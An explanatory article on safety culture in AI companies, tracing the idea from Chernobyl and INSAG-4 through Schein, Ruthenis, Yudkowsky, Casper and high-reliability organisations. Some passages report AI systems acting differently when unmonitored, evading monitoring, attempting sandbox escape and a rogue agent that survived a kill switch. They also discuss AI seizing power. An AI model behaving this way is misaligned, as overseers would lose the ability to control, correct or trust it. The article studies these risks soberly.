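# Safety culture in AI companies as a goal distinct from technical alignment

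## What safety culture means

Safety culture is the set of shared values, assumptions and habits that determine how much weight an organisation gives to safety in practice. The nuclear industry adopted the term after the 1986 Chernobyl accident, and other hazardous industries, including rail and aviation, followed. Researchers now apply it to companies that build artificial intelligence (AI). *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a company developing high-risk AI should have to show regulators that its risks stay below set limits. Most of the evidence it describes is technical, but it also suggests that the company might have to document its safety culture or score well in an independent assessment of it.

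The companies in question are mainly frontier developers, which build the most capable AI models of their day. A model is the trained program at the core of a product such as a chatbot. A company that stops producing models near the top is no longer a frontier developer, even if millions of people still use its older ones. Wasil and colleagues named OpenAI, DeepMind (part of Google) and Anthropic as the three leading companies. They borrowed a definition of frontier models as "cutting-edge, state-of-the-art, or highly capable" general-purpose systems, which leaves the boundary rather loose.

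A developer trains a model by using large amounts of data to adjust billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the output is close to what the developer wants. Staff then test the model for useful and dangerous abilities. If the company accepts the results, it releases the model, watches how people use it, and applies what it learns to the next version.

Alignment is the technical problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. It is difficult partly because good behaviour under test is weak evidence of behaviour elsewhere. Wasil and colleagues describe two models that give the same outputs across a set of situations. One has learned to follow its developer's instructions, while the other has learned to follow them under monitoring and disregard them when it infers that the evaluator is inattentive. Because those outputs can't distinguish the two models,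 researchers try to build tools that inspect a model's internal workings. Safety culture, by contrast, concerns the people around the model, including whether they use such a tool before release and how a bad result affects the release date.

### From Chernobyl to a definition

On the night of 26 April 1986, staff at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in the Soviet Union ran a test on Reactor 4 during a routine shutdown to find out how long the turbines would keep powering the main coolant pumps after the plant lost its main electricity supply. According to *Chernobyl*, an article by the safety consultancy Aerossurance, they disabled automatic shutdown devices and the emergency cooling system to create the test conditions. Explosions destroyed the reactor and spread contamination across many countries.

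The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for nuclear energy, turned to its International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, a panel of experts that advises its director general. The group's first report on the accident, published that September, introduced the term "safety culture". The group expanded on the idea in a 1988 report on basic safety principles and devoted a separate report to it in 1991 (IAEA, 1998). The 1988 report referred to the "personal dedication and accountability" of everyone whose work affects plant safety, and to an "inherently questioning attitude". By then the phrase was spreading through the nuclear literature, though nobody had settled what it meant or how to judge whether a plant had it.

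Most later writers start from a definition published five years after the term first appeared. The IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), known to specialists as INSAG-4, defines safety culture as the set of traits and attitudes, in organisations as well as in the people who work for them, that makes the safety of a nuclear plant an "overriding priority" and gives safety issues "the attention warranted by their significance".

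The definition covers organisations as well as individuals, so management structures are part of the concept, and a plant does not have a safety culture merely because its workers are careful. "Overriding priority" means that safety comes first when it conflicts with production or project schedules, and the group wanted every operator to state this plainly in its policy. The closing phrase about attention and significance means that each issue should get attention in proportion to its importance. On a strict reading, a plant that buries its staff in trivial checks may also fall short if a serious warning gets lost among them.

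In the rest of the report, the group split safety culture into two components. Managers supply a framework of defined duties, money, training, reviews and rewards, and staff at all levels respond to it. The group wanted staff to have a questioning attitude, take a rigorous and prudent approach, and communicate. It thought good procedures were not enough if people carried them out mechanically. It also expected every organisation in the industry to object that it already did all this, so it added a long appendix of questions. These include whether staff keep to procedures when a quicker method is available, and what an operator would do on reaching a written step that looked like a mistake.

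Meanwhile, the group's account of the accident changed. Its 1986 report had stressed the actions of the operating staff. In the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1993), the group drew on new information from Soviet studies and shifted the emphasis to the faulty design of the reactor's control rods and safety systems. It also discussed failings in how the whole Soviet nuclear industry regulated and managed safety. Aerossurance quotes the group's conclusion that designers, constructors, equipment manufacturers, ministries and regulators, as well as operators, had lacked an adequate safety culture. "Poor safety culture" therefore covers more than operator error. It doesn't replace a physical explanation, since the control rods were badly designed regardless of anyone's attitude. Applied to an AI company, this wider reading includes the executives who set release dates and the engineers who design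 the training, as well as the staff who run the tests.

The meaning of safety culture remained disputed after INSAG-4. *What is safety culture?*, from the British rail safety body RSSB, reports that no universal definition exists and lists several rivals, including the Confederation of British Industry's "the way we do things around here". INSAG-4's definition sets a standard, so a plant that fails to meet it can be said to lack a safety culture, whereas the Confederation's phrase describes whatever practices an organisation has, good or bad. If safety culture means the habits and assumptions that determine how much weight safety gets, every organisation has one, and the useful question is how strong it is. Wasil and colleagues use the term in this graded way, presenting a 2016 IAEA wording as the definition of a *strong* safety culture. That wording adds behaviours and institutions to INSAG-4's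 1991 definition and drops the reference to nuclear plants.

### Three levels of culture

Safety culture is one part of an organisation's culture. The most widely used account of how organisational cultures work comes from Edgar Schein, a management scholar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *Organizational Culture*, Schein (1983) defined culture as a pattern of basic assumptions that a group has learned while coping with its problems, and that has worked well enough for members to teach it to newcomers as the correct way to perceive, think and feel. Most of a culture is not visible, so Schein separated three levels by how easily they can be seen.

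Artefacts are the surface of a culture, everything a visitor can see or hear: the building, the way people dress and address each other, the stories they tell, the organisation chart, the published list of values. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a study of what AI companies could learn from past disasters, gives an example from Meta, which develops AI models as well as running Facebook and Instagram. A chief operating officer there named her conference room "Only Good News". Schein (2010), in *Organizational Culture and Leadership*, warned that artefacts are easy to observe and hard to decipher. The Egyptians and the Maya both built pyramids, but for different purposes. The room's name could reflect a dislike of unwelcome facts, as Kroll and colleagues interpret it, or it could be a joke. Their better evidence is the testimony of Frances Haugen, a former employee,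 that Meta systematically ignored its own researchers' findings about Instagram and teenage girls' mental health.

The second level is stated values, or what members say they believe and ought to do. In 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority, on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. Stated values may match what people do, or they may be aspirations or excuses, and the signatures alone are not enough to tell which. Schein gives the example of Hewlett-Packard, which officially valued consensus and teamwork, while engineers in its computer division found that they had to be competitive and political to get ahead.

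The basic assumptions lie underneath, and members take them so much for granted that they no longer notice them. In AI companies, one such assumption may be that a model is safe if it scores well on safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Kroll and colleagues list this among the industry's habits and think it mistaken, because a benchmark measures one component, and accidents can come from the way sound components, users and incentives interact. A company that held this assumption would neglect the other dangers without anyone deciding to, and a colleague who asked what the benchmark leaves out would seem to be missing the point. Schein proposed that an outsider has probably touched on a basic assumption when members refuse to discuss a subject, or think the questioner "insane" or "ignorant" for raising it.

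Assumptions begin as somebody's proposal. In Schein's illustration, sales fall at a young firm and a manager urges more advertising. At first the others treat this as one person's opinion. If they try it and sales recover, the opinion becomes a shared belief, and after further successes people forget that anyone doubted it. The same could happen at an AI company if an early head of engineering suggested a week of testing before each release. After several releases went well, employees would come to assume that testing takes a week.

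However, this kind of learning needs feedback, and severe accidents are rare. Schein noted that when a group cannot test a belief against results, its members may still confirm it to each other until they feel certain of it. Beliefs about catastrophic risk from AI seem to be a clear example. A company's staff could become very sure of their safeguards, or of their own caution, without learning much about either.

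### Climate, policy, compliance and good intentions

Safety climate is the concept closest to safety culture, and researchers often confuse the two. Climate is what staff say at a given moment, usually in a survey, about how seriously their organisation takes safety. Zohar (1980) developed a 40-item questionnaire about how much workers thought safe conduct mattered in their jobs, and tested it in 20 industrial organisations in Israel. The level of climate depended mainly on how workers saw management's attitude to safety and the relevance of safety to production. *Safety Climate in Organizations* (Griffin and Curcuruto, 2016), a review of the research since then, treats climate as a snapshot that indicates the underlying culture. People can report their perceptions more easily than assumptions they have stopped noticing. Schein accordingly classed climate as an artefact, a product of the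 culture. On this view, many surveys sold or published as measures of safety culture measure climate.

A written safety policy is also an artefact, and usually a statement of values. In AI the main example is the safety framework, a company's published policy on which model risks it tests for and how it will respond to them. Anthropic's 2023 framework, an early one, committed the company not to develop models that could substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse until its security could probably stop criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing the weights. OpenAI's first framework, also from 2023, allowed its safety researchers to "fast-track" news of a rapidly developing severe risk to the company's leaders. In INSAG-4 the nuclear group called the policy statement the primary indication of commitment at the top of a company, but it also asked whether staff at all levels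 understood and used the statement, which the text alone doesn't show.

Legal compliance is narrower still. It means meeting duties set by legislators and regulators, who can only write rules for dangers they have thought of. A 1991 report by a Soviet state committee, cited by Aerossurance, found that the Chernobyl operators had put the reactor into a dangerously unstable condition without breaking any vital operating policy, because nobody had written one that applied. Nor had anyone told the plant's staff how hazardous this type of reactor was at low power. An AI company is in a similar position whenever a new model turns out to have an ability that no rule covers. Even where good rules exist, a company can follow them as a formality. Kroll and colleagues call this symbolic compliance, and describe organisations that treat risk management as an end in itself, whether or not it reduces any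 risk.

Sincere good intentions among staff are easy to mistake for safety culture. Griffin and Curcuruto separate personal attitudes to safety from shared perceptions of how the workplace treats it. An engineer may believe "these tests are important" while also seeing that "here, we cut tests when we are late." Culture is closer to the second view, which describes the workplace, because culture concerns what many well-meaning people do under a deadline. But INSAG-4 says that the working environment greatly influences individual attitudes, and it makes managers responsible for that environment.

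### Two test cases

Two imaginary companies illustrate these distinctions. The first has an excellent safety framework, which requires it to run a full set of tests for dangerous abilities before releasing any major new model. But its staff have learned to call most new models minor updates. When a launch runs late, team leaders tell people to skip some of the tests and complete the paperwork afterwards.

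This company does well if judged by its documents, and it complies with the law if the law requires only that it publish a framework. A climate survey might or might not catch the problem. Zohar and Luria (2005) discuss nearly the same situation in an ordinary workplace, where a supervisor tells workers to disregard certain safety procedures whenever production falls behind. This creates a gap between company procedure and the group's practice, so the company and the group can have different safety climates. Employees might truthfully report that top management cares about safety while knowing that their own team does not act on it. The culture is still weak, because in practice employees attend to safety only when the schedule leaves time for it.

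A workaround alone does not prove that a company's safety culture is weak. Staff sometimes go around a procedure because it is a bad one, and they will stop respecting a test that flags harmless models every week. The nuclear group's question about the operator who meets a mistaken step helps here. The episode counts in favour of the culture if staff stop, report the faulty test and get it changed, but against it if they quietly skip the test, even when they are right about the test.

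At the second company, everyone worries about safety, but nobody has written anything down. Before a release, each researcher assumes that a colleague has checked the model for dangerous abilities. One of them finds something alarming on a Friday evening and doesn't know who could delay Monday's launch.

The definitions give different answers here. On a view like Schein's, which places the essence of culture in its assumptions, one could argue that the company has a strong safety culture and poor artefacts. By the INSAG-4 definition it has half of a safety culture, because staff are ready to respond to a framework that management never built. The second answer seems better, and Schein's own theory partly supports it. A value becomes part of a group's culture only after members have acted on it together and seen the result, and these researchers have not yet done that. They have no shared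 habit that would turn their common concern into a delayed launch. In a firm of six people, talking across a table might be enough, but a company with thousands of employees needs to decide in advance who runs the check and who can stop the release.

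## Why some researchers treat culture as a goal separate from alignment

Suppose that a research group publishes a method that reliably aligns AI systems. It protects nobody until companies use it, and they may find it slow, expensive or awkward. Some researchers therefore treat the improvement of the companies as a goal in its own right, which technical success would not bring about as a side effect. Their argument, put together from several writers, has three premises and a conclusion:

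1. An alignment method protects people only if developers adopt it and apply it correctly every time they build or run a dangerous model.
2. Using the method will cost time, money or performance.
3. People under pressure will decide whether to pay that cost.
4. So the outcome depends on the organisation as well as the method.

The conclusion is modest enough that someone can accept it and still think alignment is the harder problem or deserves most of the money. Several of the writers discussed below make stronger claims, and some well-known objections apply only to those.

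### A ten per cent surcharge

*Reshaping the AI industry* (Ruthenis, 2022), a long post on the forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical technique that solves alignment but adds 10% to the computing power any training run needs. A run that would have used $100 million of computing would cost $110 million, and one that would have taken 100 days would take 110 on the same machines. A company that can't spare the money or the time could stay within its old budget by training with about 9% less computing than planned and accepting a slightly weaker model.

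The 10% is small compared with the risk of a catastrophe, but Ruthenis did not assume that companies would accept it. They might all adopt the technique, they might ignore it, or their leaders might promise to use it as soon as their models looked dangerous and then misjudge the moment. The last seems the most plausible, because it doesn't require anyone to be callous. Each new model is only a little stronger than one that did no harm, so there is always a decent case for saving the 10% once more.

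Ruthenis also worried about researchers who adopt the technique and then apply it carelessly "even once". Suppose a company trains 100 models powerful enough to be dangerous, and its staff apply the technique correctly 99% of the time. If lapses are independent, the chance of having none is 0.99^100, or about 37%. At 99.9%, the chance rises to about 90%, but the chance that five such companies all avoid a lapse is only about 61%. Real lapses are not independent, since one tired team may cause several, and many would probably do no harm. But occasional mistakes can still leave people rather poorly protected, even if the technique always works when applied correctly.

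The technique might be much messier. Progress in AI comes largely from tinkering, and Ruthenis expected that progress in alignment would too, leaving engineers with a set of imperfect fixes to retune for each new model design. This would also require skilled people's attention, which a manager can't check as easily as a computing bill. An engineer who thought the work pointless could complete every formal step and get little of the benefit. Ruthenis doubted that a working method would change such engineers' minds if nobody could persuade them to accept some inconvenience before it existed.

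Ruthenis gave a second reason to work on attitudes, quoting an estimate that the field did 49 times as much other research as safety research. If that was even roughly right, having every researcher spend another 2% of their time on alignment would double the effort going into it, though Ruthenis expected results to grow more slowly than the hours spent. Ruthenis went well beyond the post's four-step argument in concluding that getting the AI industry to take the risk seriously was both necessary and sufficient for human survival.

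### Plans that depend on stopping

Ruthenis's surcharge is a known amount, but many proposals for aligning very capable AI could delay a company for a length of time nobody can state in advance, because they work in stages. A company uses its present systems to help align somewhat stronger ones, checks the result, and repeats. Much of the technical debate is about whether weaker systems can help with the hardest parts of the problem. Even if they can, the company must still ask before each stage whether the next system is safe to run, and stop for as long as it takes if it isn't or if nobody knows.

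Stopping development of a dangerous AI system is hard for ordinary managerial reasons. The warning signs are likely to be subtle, and people are slow to see things that would wreck their plans. If the leaders do see them and call a halt, the researchers who make models more capable suddenly have no assigned work, and they may carry on with experiments that bring the dangerous system closer. Some will fear for their jobs and press for a restart. Others will disagree with the decision, resign and use what they know to continue the work at a rival. A halt therefore depends on the beliefs of engineers who have no formal safety role, and it goes better if the company has told them in advance what they would do during it.

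Some advocates of this kind of readiness think it has to be among a company's top three priorities, and that ranking it only in the top seven achieves almost nothing. They reason that an organisation can attend to only a few things at once, and that a lower priority loses whenever it conflicts with a higher one. The exact number is a personal judgement rather than a measured threshold.

David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October 2026 and called the company's culture broken. OpenAI responded that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, according to Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'*. In Schein's terms, this response is a stated value. A record of the pauses, including the reasons for them and the names of those who could have overruled them, would be better evidence.

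### Yudkowsky's six criteria

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on catastrophic risk from AI, gave a more demanding account of what an organisation needs. An AI researcher had asked him to list the qualities of a good project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. His answer, *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, written in 2017 and published in 2022, describes several levels of performance on each of six criteria. The table gives the lowest level and the one he considered adequate.

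| Criterion | Token performance | Adequate performance |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Nobody who opposes the whole idea of alignment has control | Everyone in command, including the board, understands how hard and dangerous alignment is |
| Research closure | Staff can get away with not publishing, at some personal cost | Everyone agrees with secrecy, and staff see only what they need |
| Operational security | Random people can't wander through the building | A major government couldn't steal the code unnoticed without an unusual effort |
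| Commitment to the common good | Leaders speak vaguely about democracy and sharing the benefits | Leaders and staff have explicit long-term commitments and put avoiding harm to humanity first |
| Alignment mindset | Some leaders vaguely grasp that AI will not automatically do what they want | A technical lead able to devise new alignment measures has almost unlimited influence, and everyone expects the work to be extremely hard |
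| Resources | The project can attract more money and researchers | The project has a two-year lead over everyone else |

Safety culture covers only part of this list. It does not include money or locked server rooms, though it may include the willingness to put up with such rooms. The criteria still fit the four-step argument closely. A two-year lead gives a project time to spend on alignment without losing to a less careful rival. Yudkowsky wanted secrecy because he expected developers to spend at least a year with a powerful system that they could not yet align well enough to use for its main purpose. During that time, anybody with the code could remove the safeguards and run the system at full power. He also thought that a project that merged with a less secretive one would sink to the lower standard, so two companies could not make up for each other's weaknesses by merging.

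He considered alignment mindset the hardest criterion to meet and called it "the real killer". People who have only ordinary caution can't reliably recognise someone who thinks more deeply about what might go wrong, so a board may hire the wrong safety lead and never find out. He also doubted that a brilliant programmer with only ordinary caution could succeed by following a written alignment scheme. Parts of the scheme would turn out to be wrong or missing, and somebody on the project would have to notice and invent replacements before the project failed.

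Premise 1 assumes that the method is finished and that staff either apply it correctly or don't. For Yudkowsky, applying the method includes continuing to invent it, so the organisation and the technical work are harder to separate than the argument suggests. But he wrote that success would essentially have to go through himself or his colleague Nate Soares, with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano as a possible exception. A criterion that so few people can assess isn't much help to a board or a regulator, even if he is right about how rare the skill is.

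### Casper and the people in control

Ruthenis feared that companies would not use an alignment method, but Stephen Casper, a computer scientist and incoming professor of public policy at Harvard, is concerned about what happens when they do, because an aligned system serves the goals of whoever operates it. In 2025 he argued that alignment could be enough for safety only if no catastrophe came from the combined effects of many systems, and if the people in control were reliably benevolent and responsible. He compared AI with nuclear technology, which works quite reliably whether its users want to produce energy or destroy cities, and the continuing danger of nuclear war comes from institutions.

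Casper also thought, based on the history of wars and engineering disasters, that an AI catastrophe was very unlikely to begin with people who were following the best safety practices of their day. Chernobyl only partly supports this view, because even careful operators would have been running a reactor with a faulty design. AI is a young field, so its best existing practices may also be bad.

If powerful AI spreads to many developers, some of them will be reckless, so Casper expects the job of making AI safe never to be finished. He wants more effort put into government capacity, transparency, accountability and disaster preparation. Companies' safety culture is a small part of that programme, which relies mostly on outside checks.

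Casper went further in June 2026 in *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE*, an interview hosted by Liron Shapira. He said that he supported a pause in AI development and would also like to halt research on aligning superintelligent systems (those far more capable than any human) with their creators' goals. His reasons, given in earlier writing, are that better alignment might bring powerful systems sooner, make deliberate misuse more effective, and give a few companies enormous power. Shapira, who also favours a pause, objected that alignment teams already do too little. The four-step argument doesn't support Casper's position on research, because in that argument a working alignment method is worth having.

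### Objections to the premises

The words "every time" in premise 1 are the easiest to dispute. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* describes a view that fits them, in which AI's abilities will jump sharply at AGI and developers will get only one attempt. Yudkowsky and Soares hold this view, while Christiano and the staff of major AI companies do not. If failures arrive one at a time and stay small, a company can release a model, watch what goes wrong and fix it, an approach OpenAI calls iterative deployment. The 37% chance of a clean record would then matter much less, because the company would usually fix the problem after a lapse.

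People who have worked at OpenAI disagree about how well iterative deployment has worked. The AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) collected their reactions to Robinson's resignation. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at the company, regretted having helped to spread the phrase "iterative deployment". He still thought that developers should learn from experience, but he objected to releasing models with known flaws, which speeds up releases but not learning. An OpenAI employee who writes as "roon" called the approach a massive success. He replied that if AI had now become too dangerous to scale much further, people would have learned this through gradual release. Both positions depend on staff noticing failures and acting on them, so a weaker form of premise 1 holds even if single mistakes are not fatal.

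Gradual progress may also give less protection than it appears to. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who used to work as a physicist at an engineering firm, draws an analogy with the fear that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere. Testing a bomb with one-tenth of the yield, then one with two-tenths, doesn't make the full-sized test safe. In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, he argues that at some point AI systems will first be able to seize power permanently, and that no safe test can fully reproduce that situation. This argument applies whether AI gets there slowly or suddenly.

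Premise 2 fails if alignment pays for itself, as it sometimes does, because a model that does what its users intend is easier to sell. Mowshowitz thinks everyday safety problems have limited the usefulness of AI for years. Ruthenis wanted to take advantage of this incentive by favouring research that companies would adopt out of self-interest, such as mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model works internally. Some of Ruthenis's critics went further, arguing that alignment and capability are so closely linked that a group able to solve the hard parts of alignment would also be ahead in building AI.

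Commercial interest probably won't lead companies to make AI reliable enough, though. An engineer with long experience of large cloud systems, commenting on Byrnes, wrote that each gain in reliability beyond about 99.9% costs far more than the previous one, and that the company also has to leave out features and make changes more slowly. Customers may be content with an assistant that fails once in a thousand tasks, but if a single failure could be catastrophic, the company needs much more reliability than they would ask for.

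A government could try to get around premise 3 by making the method compulsory, so that people under pressure had no choice about using it. Mowshowitz considered various laws and company commitments and concluded that none had any hope of working without a strong safety culture, because people determined to game a rule will find a way. Others think regulation creates such cultures, and point out that firms with well-developed risk management usually answer to a strict regulator. These views are compatible, because even if regulation makes companies careful, the outcome still depends on their being careful. Agreement among rivals could also reduce the pressure, which is part of the case for coordination.

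### Whether a serious industry would be enough

Critics objected to both parts of Ruthenis's stronger claim, that a serious industry is necessary and sufficient for survival. They said it was not sufficient because somebody would still have to solve the technical problem before anyone could safely use powerful AI. Winning over every company would only delay the danger, they argued, because computing would get cheaper and published ideas would accumulate until a hacker working at home could build a dangerous system.

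They also doubted that it was necessary. It might be enough for the people working on alignment to stay ahead of everyone else, and if alignment and capability go together, anyone who solved alignment would probably already be in front. If so, fewer organisations would need a good safety culture, perhaps only one. But that organisation would still need it, because it would have to use its own alignment method under the pressure of being first.

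Yudkowsky is pessimistic about whether a good safety culture would be enough, despite his long list of organisational criteria. When an anonymous participant in *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* asked whether his gloom came mainly from technical or social problems, he said technical. Even if the social situation improved enormously, he said, a handful of cooperating projects could not stop somebody else from building AGI between three months and two years later, with fatal results.

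A critic made a similar argument in reply to Casper. If nobody solves alignment, knowledge of how to build powerful and uncontrollable systems will spread, and running them will be very profitable. Institutions would then have to restrain everyone indefinitely, and one failure might be enough to cause a disaster. The critic added that some laboratories handle dangerous viruses without adequate containment, but that this is no reason to stop inventing better containment. In the critic's view, the world needs both people who develop it and people who get laboratories to use it.

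Another critic doubted that the institutional task would go on forever. Aligned systems much more capable than people could help solve the coordination problems that existing institutions fail to solve, so the dangerous period might last a few decades at most. That would make the habits of today's companies more important, because these companies may build the systems that humanity later relies on, but it would weaken the case for working on permanent institutions.

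Much of the disagreement is about how good alignment methods already are. Casper told his critics that existing methods were more likely than not good enough. Anyone who believes this will see the remaining danger in the people who control AI. His critics expect future systems to differ from present ones in ways that make alignment much harder. If they are right, even an excellent institution would be in charge of systems that nobody knows how to make safe.

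### The limits of ordinary care

Robinson also complains about institutions, but he disagrees with Casper about the state of the science. In an interview that Mowshowitz quotes, he said that alignment is a science problem and that the companies don't lack resources or effort, but "we don't know how". Mint reported that his resignation essay called for AI companies to draw more on safety expertise from other fields, and for new science before they build significantly more capable systems.

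In WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), Robinson explains why care alone would eventually stop being enough. Developers keep an AI system in a sandbox, a closed computing environment, while also training it in skills that include breaking out of sandboxes. Once the system is better at escaping than its developers are at containing it, they have to rely on it being motivated to do the right thing. Extra checks and backup systems can strengthen the sandbox, but developers would still need to work out how to give the system the right motives.

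Mowshowitz agrees with Robinson that OpenAI's culture is broken, but thinks the culture Robinson wants would have suited the systems of six months earlier. For superintelligence, Mowshowitz writes, ordinary industrial care "will not cut it". Joshua Achiam of OpenAI has been more hopeful about such care. In 2021 he wrote that safety practices common in other engineering professions would be enough, and that people worried about extinction were making a very dumb mistake by rejecting them wholesale. In 2022 he called for a specification hundreds of pages long, setting out how AI should behave in each area of use and what errors would be acceptable. When Robinson resigned, Achiam agreed with his main criticism, that these professional practices were not well enough established in AI safety.

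Byrnes wrote partly in answer to Achiam's earlier remarks. He describes high-reliability engineering as starting with exact knowledge of what a device must do and under what conditions. Engineers must also understand how the device works in enough detail to predict test results. They then compare the measurements with the predictions to find anything their model left out. If the device passes a test for unexpected reasons, that is a bad sign. Some of his colleagues built a component for the Parker Solar Probe this way, and it worked on its first trip into the sun's outer atmosphere, where no trial run was possible.

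An owner might want an AGI to found and run a company as successful as Amazon. In 1994 nobody could have written instructions for running a modern cloud computing business, because nobody had thought of one. The AGI would be valuable because it could do things its owner couldn't specify. A list of prohibitions doesn't solve the problem either. A system that obeys only the letter of the list will find loopholes however long the list is, and if developers could make it obey the spirit, a single line telling it not to do bad things would work as well as 300 pages.

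Byrnes considers the engineers' standards the bare minimum for getting something right on the first attempt. He thinks researchers must find an equivalent for AGI, probably one that specifies the system's motives instead of its actions, but that AI companies seem to lack the ability, the culture and the time to do such work, and mostly the desire as well. His argument supports treating culture as a separate goal, but it also shows that culture can't replace knowledge, because even a conscientious team needs somebody who knows what to put on its checklist.

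One commenter objected that Byrnes's standard was too high, and that engineers could still make AI very reliable at narrow tasks, just as vehicle engineering is useful without solving every problem that cars cause. Byrnes replied that a car that performs perfectly on a dry indoor track may fail in cold rain. He accepted that AI could become highly reliable in familiar conditions, but he was concerned about unfamiliar ones, where developers have less evidence and a greater need for understanding.

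### Four combinations

The two sides agree most about the case where alignment is solved and companies have a strong safety culture. Companies then have a method that works and they use it, so both sides expect AI systems to do what their developers intend. Casper would still worry that a careful company could gain too much power over the public or sell an obedient system to a customer with bad intentions, and he would want outside institutions able to prevent either.

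Most of these writers expect disaster if a company's culture is weak and alignment is unsolved, but they disagree about which to fix first. Those who emphasise culture expect staff to miss or suppress the warnings, while those who emphasise the technical problem reply that a company which heeded every warning still wouldn't know how to fix the model. Casper worries less about extinction from a rogue superintelligence than about a few companies becoming extremely powerful while the public grows helpless.

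If alignment is solved but culture is weak, much depends on how easy the solution is to adopt. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky imagines receiving a textbook from a hundred years in the future that contains all the simple ideas that work robustly. He thinks people could then probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He compares the advance to replacing one basic component of neural networks with another that is simpler and works better. Companies adopted that component without any campaign to improve their culture, and an alignment method with the same advantages might spread as easily. Ruthenis expects something closer to the 10% surcharge, or a collection of awkward fixes, which companies with a weak culture could fail to use. Even a textbook would not resolve Casper's worry about the people in control.

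The most disputed case is a company with a strong safety culture while alignment remains unsolved. People who put culture first expect the company to recognise the danger, refuse to run the system and keep refusing while research continues. Yudkowsky expects somebody else to build it within two years. Both could be right, in which case the value of the delay depends on how fast alignment research progresses. If researchers had a 10% chance of solving alignment in any given year, two extra years would give them a 19% chance of finishing in time. At 1% a year, they would have about a 2% chance, and another company would most likely cause the same disaster despite the first company's restraint.

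## Habits of organisations that rarely have accidents

INSAG-4 set out what a safety culture ought to be. Other researchers instead studied how staff worked at what they called high-reliability organisations, which run dangerous operations for long periods with very few serious accidents. Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts led the early studies, which covered nuclear power plants, aircraft carriers and the electrical power grid.

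In 1999 the management scholars Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld condensed the findings into five habits, which the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich later summarised for AI researchers in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018). The original researchers chose organisations for their good records, so they could not say how many accident-prone organisations had the same habits. The five habits are therefore best read as plausible explanations of success and as a list of things to look for.

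### The five habits in an AI company

The first habit is preoccupation with failure. Staff assume that their system can fail in ways nobody has seen yet. They report every mistake, study near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not), and treat a long period without incidents as a sign that they are not looking hard enough. At an AI company, a visitor could pick ten entries from the log of near misses and find out whether anyone explained them and what the company changed as a result. This would be more informative than the number of entries. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly investigating tens of thousands of incidents in the autumn of 2026, including attempts by models to evade monitoring. A number that large could come from careful monitoring, badly behaved models,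 or both. After a round of tests that found nothing, a company with this habit might plant a flaw in a model to see whether its testers caught it.

Mowshowitz says Anthropic has put real effort into its culture, but he has also met people there who believe they will muddle through because they are better at operations than their rivals. This is one person's impression from conversations. If the attitude is common at Anthropic, the company has something close to the opposite of this habit.

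Reluctance to simplify means keeping several explanations of an event alive until the evidence separates them. High-reliability organisations hire people with unusual training, rotate jobs and hold frequent reviews in which colleagues try to prove each other wrong. Since this causes arguments, they value the ability to handle disagreement as much as technical knowledge. Anthropic disclosed that its model Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of test runs. If ordinary use resembled the test, a million runs would produce about 15,000 attempts, though developers often design tests to tempt a model. The attempts could be a rare quirk, which is the explanation staff in a hurry might settle on. The test might also have contained a confusing instruction, or the model might try only when it finds a way out, in which case the rate would rise as it got better at finding one. An outsider could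 check whether the release report lists such rival explanations and describes an experiment to choose between them.

Sensitivity to operations is easier to check. It means that a small group always knows in detail what the system is doing and keeps checking whether known inputs explain its behaviour. One could test this by phoning the person on duty at an AI company at three in the morning and asking how many AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves, such as writing and running code) have internet access, who started them and what they are for. If the answer takes days, nobody is keeping track. During training, the same group would investigate a sudden jump in a model's test scores before anyone treated it as progress.

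Teams with a commitment to resilience prepare for surprises by rehearsing how to combine familiar procedures in new ways and how to form a group at short notice to deal with a problem that no procedure covers. A developer could halt a training run without warning, withdraw a released model or cut off a set of agents, and time each step. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* mentions an incident in 2026 in which a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent. A drill using the real switch on a harmless agent might have exposed the fault earlier.

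Weick and his colleagues first called the fifth habit under-specification of structures, and Weick and Sutcliffe later renamed it deference to expertise. Decisions go to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever their rank. Managers are always available, and anyone can raise an alarm and stop the operation, which requires protecting people who report problems. News of an anomaly spreads through the whole organisation instead of going up a fixed chain of command, in the hope that it will reach someone who understands it. At an AI company, the best evidence of this habit would be when a junior engineer last stopped a training run and what happened to that engineer afterwards.

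This last habit conflicts with Yudkowsky's demand for secrecy, under which staff see only what they need. A company can't know in advance who needs to see a strange result. It could share descriptions of odd behaviour widely and restrict access to code and weights, but a good description of a dangerous ability may itself be sensitive.

### Perrow's objection

The sociologist Charles Perrow had already argued that some systems will have catastrophic accidents however well people run them. His book *Normal Accidents* came out in 1984, after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and the high-reliability studies were partly a response to it. His argument applies to systems whose parts interact in complex ways that operators can't foresee and may not understand even during an accident. These systems must also be tightly coupled, with so little slack that one failure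 sets off the next before anyone can intervene. Under these conditions, small faults will eventually combine into a disaster. Perrow called this a normal accident because it follows from the nature of the system, however rarely it occurs.

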